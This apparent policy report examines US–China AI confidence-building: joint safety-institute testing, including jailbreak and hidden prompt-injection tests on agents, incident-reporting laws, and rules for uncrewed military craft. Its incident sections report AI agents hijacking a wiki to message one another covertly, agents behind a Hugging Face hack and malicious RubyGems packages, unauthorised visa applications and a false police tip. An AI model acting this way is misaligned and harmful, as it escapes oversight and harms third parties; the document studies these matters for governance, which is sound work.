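The UK and US governments agreed on a memorandum on April 1, 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also planned to share information on all their activities, within the limits of national law and their contracts. Private companies own the most advanced models, and an institute that sees an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer may not be free to share everything it learns.

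Shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, Britain announced a similar partnership with Canada's institute, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI).

The first joint pre-release tests went beyond the memorandum, whose only testing commitment was for a public model. In autumn 2024, Anthropic gave both institutes early access to an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' "separate but complementary tests" of the model's safeguards and its skills in biology, hacking and software development. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on October 22. Both institutes found that jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) often worked.

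Two months later the institutes did the same for OpenAI's o1, which compared well with other models on the American hacking tests but less well on the British ones. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45 percent of the 40 American challenges, while the best of the other models solved 35 percent. On the easier "apprentice" tasks in the British set, o1 solved 36 percent and the best of the others solved 46 percent. Both results could be accurate, because the two sets test different skills. In the American set, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had completed.

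Even these close partners kept some information from the public. Britain did not publish its biology findings for either model, and its institute had developed 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) helped the American institute with the hacking tests of o1.

### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The members planned to work together on research, testing and common guidance, and to include countries at different stages of development. The United States was the first chair.

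No two member states treat each other as military competitors. Most are treaty allies of the United States. Singapore is not, but it hosts American ships and aircraft, and the United States designated Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024.

### Three joint testing exercises

The network's members held three joint exercises in its first year, and published or presented the results around three of their meetings.

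| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models working as agents |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a test in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking challenges |
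| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | Nine members, without the US | Nine members, without the US |

For the first exercise, the three institutes chose a model that anyone could download and used tests they knew were too easy for it, because they wanted to compare their methods more than to measure the model's abilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes weekly meetings of technical staff in October and November 2024.

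On the mathematics test, the Singaporean team first recorded 89.9 percent correct answers and the American team 96.4 percent, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

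The teams' reading comprehension scores still differed after debugging. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. How capable a model appears therefore depends partly on how much effort the tester puts into getting good answers from it. Allies can clear up a discrepancy like the nine-point gap between the American and British scores in a meeting, but a rival might take it as evidence of cheating.

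The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two models' safeguards in different languages. Singapore led the tests, which used about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and nonviolent crime, and jailbreaks. Institutes translated the prompts into nine languages besides English, and native speakers checked an AI model's grading of the answers. Safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, by up to 10 or 15 percent. Literal translations were inadequate, partly because English names made Japanese or Telugu prompts unnatural. Models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so testers could not identify refusals just by looking for the word "no".

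In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, of which Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless in themselves, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. One model behaved safely in about 46 percent of cases on average and the other in about 23 percent, well below the rates for the chat models in the second exercise.

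The institutes had trouble agreeing on what counted as safe. Annotators differed, for example, over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. AI graders disagreed with human ones in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. These institutes were on friendly terms and used a common guide, so American and Chinese officials would probably find it even harder to agree on which AI behavior is serious enough to report.

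Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking strand, using 119 challenges from two public sets. They changed one setting at a time, such as the tools available to the agent or the amount of text it could produce. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) emphasizes that small changes in design can greatly affect results, but most changes in this strand had little effect. The choice of challenges mattered far more. The models failed nearly all of the harder set whatever the settings. On the easier set, each model solved about half of the challenges on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability.

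The United States took part only in the first exercise. The second came within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office, so the change of administration is the most likely reason the country stopped. The institutes in the hacking strand still used test software that the American institute had published.

### New names and a security mission

Both founding institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. The government said the institute would concentrate on security risks, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included assessing foreign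 adversaries' AI systems and looking for security flaws and foreign influence in them.

The renaming changed the institutes' stated missions more than their testing. They had tested models for hacking and biological skills since 2024, and the NSA had helped before the renaming. But the American institute now had an official duty to study rivals' models, which would make it an awkward host for an exchange with China.

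By November 2026 the American institute had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's term for AI. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Allies may still receive its findings privately, but China and other outsiders depended on what it published.

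### The network's work in 2026

Like its founders before it, the network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fit the members' work, which had mostly been working out how to measure AI systems, and it suited an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety.

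Before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the members published a list of what they agreed on and what remained unsettled, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met again in Seoul in July and completed their first joint guidance, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep records, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The advice on comparing results and getting the best performance addresses problems the three teams met in the 2024 pilot. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators as well as governments. The members planned to work on agents next.

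Individual members also addressed the open questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details such as working jailbreaks or test questions on chemical weapons. Rivals would need a similar rule to separate what a tester can safely disclose from what could help an attacker.

Joint exercises and evaluation sharing among the network's members have counted as "used" on the five-level scale since November 2024, when the pilot exposed an error in one team's results and the teams corrected it. Both measures were still "not taken up" between the United States and China on December 5, 2026, because all that was publicly known about an exchange of testing practices was that the United States expected the new dialogue to include one.

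### China outside the network

The network grew out of a statement on scientific cooperation that accompanied the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. China had joined neither the statement nor the declaration, and it had no body that called itself an AI safety institute when the network began. The lack of an institute cannot fully explain China's absence from the founding members, since the mission statement allows any "government mandated" office that works on AI safety and evaluation, and several Chinese agencies could have qualified, so the choice of founders was evidently also political.

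In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The association is a coalition of research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It has no large testing staff of its own, so a foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would probably have to work with one of the members.

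Singapore is the network's most plausible link to China. It led much of the joint testing, has staff who work in Mandarin and keeps good relations with Beijing. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions drew up a shared list of research priorities, published as the Singapore Consensus. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series. Both help researchers learn what their counterparts worry about, but neither commits any government to act or is known to have led to a joint test by Chinese and American institutes.

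### American and British tests of Chinese models

The United States and Britain could test many Chinese models without China's cooperation because Chinese companies often publish the weights, the numerical values that let anyone run a model on their own computers. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models. In 2026, Britain's AISI tested the hacking capabilities of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

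In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the ability of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, to carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The press had reported the test results by July 24. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

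Such results could make the two governments less likely to misread each other. Officials in Washington have less reason to panic at the release of a new Chinese model if they know it is far behind American models at hacking. Beijing can also learn from the published figures how the Americans judge Chinese progress, which is useful if it fears that they overestimate it.

But the information comes from only one side, and Chinese officials have some reason to distrust it. The 2024 pilot showed that testers can change a score by several points by putting more or less work into the instructions. That alone could hardly explain a 44-point gap, although the tests were different and the comparison is rough. A bigger problem is that the American institute works for a government that wants to show its own companies lead. If Chinese testers had taken part, or had received the code and logs as Singapore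 did, Beijing would have had more reason to accept the result.

### Whether exchange among allies builds confidence

On a strict reading of the definition, the network's testing exercises are not confidence-building measures, because members such as Britain and Japan do not fear attack from each other. The Helsinki agreement of 1975 mattered because its members came from both sides of the Cold War. NATO countries were also agreeing on common standards for ammunition and radios in those years, but this was not thought to reduce the risk that one ally would misread another's military exercise.

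The catalogs are worded more loosely. Shoker and colleagues proposed joint red teaming without saying that the participants had to come from rival countries. By that standard, governments adopted the proposal almost as written. They may well have done so for reasons other than confidence-building, since the British summary of the 2024 memorandum presents it as a way to make AI safer and never mentions confidence-building.

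Supporters of the network can argue that it prepares for exchanges with rivals. Governments need to work out how to test the same model and get the same result, and this is easier to do first among friendly governments. The institutes have published much of this work. Britain's test platform, Inspect, and Singapore's, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), are free to use, as are the prompts from the second exercise. A Chinese laboratory could now repeat that exercise and compare its scores with the published ones.

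The 2024 pilot would also be easy to repeat with Chinese participants. It took about two months and used a public model and public tests, and the teams had to share only ordinary test code and the model's answers. A repeat would reveal nothing about either side's weapons. Engineers from both sides could practice working out why their results differ when both teams have reported honestly, before they have to do so for an important result.

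The methods that are easiest to share are also the least relevant to a rivalry, which weakens this argument. Tests on school mathematics or fraud in Kiswahili involve few secrets, whereas tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids are sensitive enough that governments keep many of them private even when they work with allies. The network's membership does not support the argument either. It had ten members at its launch and the same ten in July 2026, so no new government, rival or otherwise, had joined because of its methods.

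Critics can go further and argue that the cooperation hardens the divide between two blocs. An institute that first tested American models with Britain was testing a Chinese one with Britain less than two years later. In a joint report in November 2026, congressional committee chairmen compared Chinese models to the Huawei telecommunications equipment that the United States had paid billions to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They recommended working with allies, sharing information on threats and penalizing Chinese companies that extract capabilities from American models. If the institutes' joint work becomes part of that program, Beijing will have good reason to see it as a tool of competition. China has meanwhile gathered its own partners in the World AI Cooperation Organization.

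The same report also found that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Officials who believe this will not trust a Chinese model just because it passed a test, no matter who ran the test.

The network probably did not cause the division, because the dispute over American chip controls is older than any of the institutes and had already overshadowed the Geneva talks. The network's members could still widen or narrow the division, depending mainly on what they publish. Chinese engineers can check and use test methods and results that are open to everyone. The American institute's decision to stop publishing has therefore weakened the best argument for counting its work with allies as confidence-building.

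## Model documentation and incident reports required at home

The OpenAI–Berkeley workshop of 2023 proposed incident sharing and model documentation (items 2 and 3 of its twelve measures) as ways to build confidence between states. By December 2026 the EU, California and China had rules requiring companies to describe their models and report incidents to a regulator or the public, but the rules did not require any government to inform another.

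The table compares them with a voluntary questionnaire from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | What the public sees | Whether another government sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Some summaries of safety frameworks and model reports | Possibly, under a confidentiality arrangement |
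| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and a yearly summary of incidents | The US federal government may; the law does not mention foreign ones |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Names of registered services | No known arrangement |
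| G7 Hiroshima process | Organizations that volunteer | The OECD | The completed questionnaires | Yes, because they are public |

### The EU's deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer is on the list.

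The code's Safety and Security chapter sets four deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model played a part:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights.
- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

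The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. Until the company resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The public sees much less. Companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. Under the code's Transparency Chapter, the AI Office receives a model's technical documentation only if it asks, and companies need only consider publishing it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep information confidential but allows them to exchange it with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

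OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. It also filed a report about agents that took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the second report but would not say when it arrived. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

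What companies must report is less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that lawmakers defined a serious incident with finished AI systems in mind, before they added rules on models. The definition covers harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so it might exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and the code include serious cyber breaches, but neither is binding. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

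### California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

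The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a company may put this information in a system card or model card. SB 53 therefore comes very close to the workshop's proposal, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) traces the law instead to recommendations from experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024.

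Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and a plain description. State officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public gets only a yearly summary.

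The Hugging Face hack showed how narrow the definition of a reportable incident is. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. For example, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A company may not be able to judge that without the investigation a report is supposed to prompt.

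California officials said the hack fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. The hack therefore led to a report in Brussels but did not require one in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way California does.

LawAI reports that Newsom's September order called for a broader definition that would include loss-of-control incidents like this one. The order asks state agencies to recommend amendments, which the legislature would still have to pass. His office announced further steps on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

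### China's reporting and emergency rules

China regulated earlier, but with different dangers in mind. Its Interim Measures of August 2023 apply to generative AI services for the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria, which include upholding "core socialist values", avoiding discrimination and being adequately reliable.

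Article 14 of the Interim Measures contains the main reporting duty. Providers must remove illegal content, correct the model if necessary, and report to the authorities both the content and any misuse by users. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, notes that the article is not directly tied to catastrophic events.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued emergency guidelines that set out ten categories of AI incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and advise companies to monitor their systems' inputs and outputs. But they are advisory, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security rather than catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to test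 for these risks and commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities.

Foreign governments can learn little from this system. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of registered services but not their security assessments. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Another developer, Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks. This could alert the Chinese government quickly, but the US government would learn of the incident only if Chinese officials shared the warning.

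### The G7 questionnaire and rules elsewhere

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In February 2025, the OECD began collecting reports on how organizations apply it. Participants answer questions about how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers online. The answers are self-reported, and the framework does not require a new report after each incident.

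This arrangement is the most useful of the four to foreign governments because anyone can read the answers. But the G7 governments are already allies, and the first round of reports in 2025 included none from a major Chinese developer.

Few other governments place binding duties on the companies that build these models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. It found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that none of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

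China and the EU also adopted rules on content provenance (item 4). China's rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark such content so that software can detect it. Neither gives governments a way to ask each other whether a suspicious video is genuine.

### Informing a regulator and reassuring a rival

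An incident report filed confidentially with EU or Chinese authorities can't reassure a rival government that never sees it, even if it contains what that government wants to know, such as whether an intrusion was an accident or whether the other country's laboratories can control their models. Regulators use incident reports to decide whether a company has broken the rules and what it should fix.

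Publishing every report might also lead companies to write less. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that a candid report may show what a company knew and when, which would help anyone suing or prosecuting it.

A published system card avoids some of these difficulties, since Chinese officials can read an American company's card as easily as American officials can. Legal duties also make the cards somewhat more believable than they were in 2023, because California's attorney general can now seek penalties from a company that breaks the law.

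But the cards leave out much of what a rival would most want to know. They describe models that a company is releasing, whereas an internal OpenAI model "not intended for public release" was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Large developers in California send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The cards also reveal little about how armed forces use AI. Even an accurate card can alarm a rival if it describes a large advance in hacking ability.

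On the five-level scale, model documentation has rated "working" as a domestic measure in California since January 2026. The EU's incident reporting has rated "used" since OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack. Model documentation between the United States and China still rated "not taken up" on December 5, 2026, because neither government had promised to give the other any.

### What Washington would know

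These rules could still support confidence-building indirectly. A government can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about, so domestic reporting may have to come first. The July hack supports this argument. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. No general federal law required OpenAI to tell Washington, and the state laws arguably did not apply. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials might have had nothing to tell Beijing during those five days.

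The federal position changed in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. None were processed. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

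The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They defined a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions without instructions and compromising its operator's controls. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, so it would cover many events that California's law does not. The agencies also set up channels for reporting near misses. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

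By December 5 the federal government had demanded reports, but there was no publicly known penalty for withholding them. That weakens the American side of the incident channel, though perhaps less than the argument implies, because governments also learn of incidents in other ways. For example, Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and outside researchers discovered the agents on the German wiki.

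A stronger legal duty would also not help when a company has not noticed what its model did. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even the EU's two-day deadline would not have started until the company knew. Better monitoring inside laboratories would probably do more than a shorter legal deadline to make warnings possible within hours.

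Information must also reach whoever sends the warning. California may forward reports to the federal government but is not required to, and the federal government has not said how reports under Michael's process would reach the US–China channel. Reports may reach the channel more directly in China, where the Cyberspace Administration already receives some company reports and is one of the agencies that the IAPS researchers suggested for the channel. But the binding duty in the Interim Measures mainly covers illegal content and misuse, so the agency may learn promptly about a forbidden chatbot answer but much later about an agent that has escaped its test environment.

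## Measures that rival governments did not take up, and the full comparison

By December 5, 2026, the United States and China had taken up six of the twelve measures in some form. They had not taken up model documentation, content provenance, joint exercises, evaluation sharing, rules of the road for autonomous systems, or disclosure of computing sites and internal capabilities. They had also not acted on two ideas outside the twelve, advance notice of large training runs and inspections of data centers. Officials may have discussed some of these in private, so "not taken up" means only that no known public statement or program shows otherwise.

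### Joint exercises and shared tests

Rivals could rehearse an AI crisis without revealing any software, since a table-top exercise needs only a scenario and players. In 2023 Shoker and colleagues suggested that competitors could hold such exercises in unofficial talks. They also proposed adding foundation models to Locked Shields, an annual exercise at NATO's cyber defense center that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. China and Russia are very unlikely to attend a NATO exercise, so that version would serve allies. The workshop participants warned that even simulations can be hard to organize where trust is low.

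There is no public sign that American and Chinese officials have rehearsed an AI crisis together. Researchers have run their own exercises. CNAS used one for its 2024 report on uncrewed systems to test how its proposed rules would hold up in a hypothetical US–China crisis. Such exercises can improve a proposal, but they do not give the officials who would handle a real crisis practice with their counterparts.

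Shoker and colleagues published the fullest design for shared tests in March 2024. After a first exchange among the endorsers of the Political Declaration, two or more governments could hold private sessions in which each watches a model respond to hostile requests. If they came to trust each other enough, they could then exchange the requests themselves.

To reward participation, participants in the 2023 workshop also suggested that states that accept monitoring could gain access to shared data and testing facilities. They conceded that this might not tempt the United States and China, which already have plenty of data. They also thought it safer to start early, while the shared datasets would contain only public information, because later models might discover dangerous compounds that nobody had yet described. Neither government is known to have tried the idea in the next three years.

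### Training runs, data centers and inspections

States have long announced activities that a rival could mistake for an attack. Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches even after it invaded Ukraine. The UN list of outer-space measures that Puscas reproduces includes notice of planned spacecraft launches. An AI equivalent would be a short notice that a company is about to start an unusually large training run or release a much more capable model.

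The main catalogs contain no such notice, and the nearest proposal is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring by an international coalition. The proposal is arms control because it limits capability.

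A bare notice would require less of governments, but it would become less informative each year. According to *The Closing Window*, better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a government that announced only its largest training runs could soon omit important ones. Developers also often learn what a model can do only after training and testing it, so a notice sent at the start of training could not describe the result.

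Lists of data centers would be fairly easy to compile, because a small number of large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power. But a list may be incomplete. *The Closing Window* warns that states may hold many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to have them tracked. A rival that suspected this might be more worried by a list of only the civilian sites than by no list.

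Inspections could settle such doubts, and several papers propose them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building an international AI agency in five phases, beginning with evaluations of frontier models and ending with trial audits and inspections of data centers. Allied governments have done much of the work in the first two phases, since the second is to develop the network of AI safety institutes. The Berkeley researchers would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. If states could not trust any monitoring device, *The Closing Window* suggests as a last resort that they switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power.

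Voluntary visits are a milder version. In 2013 a UN group of experts recommended visits to space launch sites and flight control centers, with the hosts deciding what to show. In 2026 the REAIM summit in A Coruña suggested similar visits to military facilities, but neither the United States nor China signed its text.

### How rules for autonomous craft would work

Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft are the best developed of the missing measures, and the two rivals would not have to start from nothing. They have a 2014 memorandum on safe encounters at sea and in the air, a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft, and a multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who also wrote the CNAS report, finds gaps in all three:

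- The 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It warns commanders against shining a laser at people on another ship, but does not cover blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.
- The 2015 supplement is ambiguous about how an uncrewed aircraft should avoid a collision, and offers little guidance for two uncrewed aircraft that meet.
- The multinational code also leaves out uncrewed vessels and provides no way to communicate with them.

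CNAS recommends closing these gaps in steps. The United States would first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, alongside partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then negotiate small amendments with China through their regular maritime talks, and only later seek a fuller agreement that includes a ban on nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side could suspend the rules, apart from the nuclear ban, at any time.

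Suppose an uncrewed American patrol vessel meets a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea. Under the fuller agreement, the vessel would broadcast its position, and the frigate's crew could radio the vessel's operators ashore on a known frequency. Both ships would follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions. The frigate's crew would not dazzle the vessel's cameras or jam its controls, and they would not board it without permission. If the operators lost control of the vessel, they would send an agreed signal that it had "gone rogue", so that the Chinese captain would not mistake a sudden turn toward the frigate for an attack. Officers from both navies could discuss any violation at their next annual meeting.

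The signal that a vessel is out of control would probably be the hardest part to get right. It could save lives if the captain receiving it believed it, but a government could also send it falsely to excuse a deliberate approach. Operators might hesitate to use it because it would reveal to a rival that the vessel could not respond.

Each side can check compliance with most of the other rules from outside. A passing ship's crew can see whether a drone carries weapons on its exterior, how it moves and what lights it shows, and can compare the drone's broadcast position with radar. CNAS lists several things that outsiders cannot readily check, including whether a craft is under remote control or acting on its own, and when its software would open fire. The proposed rules therefore deal mainly with conduct. That focus also suits China, which, according to CNAS, tends to see intrusive verification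 as an advantage for the stronger party.

The same list shows why a rival might not believe a mark of autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre compare marking to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, but a rival can't see software the way it can see missiles. They add that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign crew could easily misread a light meaning "partly autonomous". A mark that showed only whether anyone was on board would be simpler and more useful, because a captain could tell from it which rules apply.

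Encounter rules also have a mixed record. The 1972 agreement made collisions between American and Soviet warships fewer and less severe, but Soviet ships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Chinese warships have made dangerous approaches despite the existing memorandum. CNAS doubts that a similar agreement would have saved the American drone over the Black Sea in 2023, because the Russian pilot seems to have interfered with it on purpose. Its exercise also suggested that both sides might ignore the rules in a serious crisis, when each could use drones to pressure the other without risking lives. The rules would be most useful in ordinary times, when they could prevent an accident from starting a crisis.

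### The missing rules in November 2026

American and Chinese officers had an obvious opportunity to discuss uncrewed craft when they reviewed the existing encounter rules in Shanghai in November 2026. Neither China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) mentions the subject. Both accounts come from the Chinese side, and neither gives the topics for the 2027 meetings, which could include uncrewed craft.

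The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) reported before the September summit that the two countries had also been discussing better military channels. Such channels would help after a collision between drones, but neither crew would learn from them how to avoid one.

The idea of an autonomous incidents agreement has had steady support outside government. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study one, and a workshop on the subject that included people from governments and militaries. One participant guessed that the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone had in all the years before. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, a Chinese officer, argued for US–China confidence-building measures on military AI in a February 2020 article, citing the 1972 agreement. The policy brief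 *Trust by Design?* was still calling for such measures in December 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz also treats the autonomous incidents agreement as a proposal, and suggests building it on the maritime talks.

It may be too early to call this a failure. CNAS sought measures that could take effect within roughly five to fifteen years of 2024, although it hoped for amendments to existing agreements at the early end of that range. The absence is more noticeable because the two militaries already meet regularly and would not need to create a new forum.

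### Refused, unanswered or never raised

Governments refused some of the missing measures, nobody officially proposed others, and some fall in between. A refusal is much stronger evidence of a government's preferences than the absence of a measure that nobody officially proposed.

American officials publicly ruled out joint research with China before the Geneva talks of 2024, which is the closest thing to an outright refusal. The evidence of refusal is weaker for table-top exercises and military visits. The United States and China declined to sign the A Coruña text, which includes both measures, but they may have objected to other parts of it or to the whole process.

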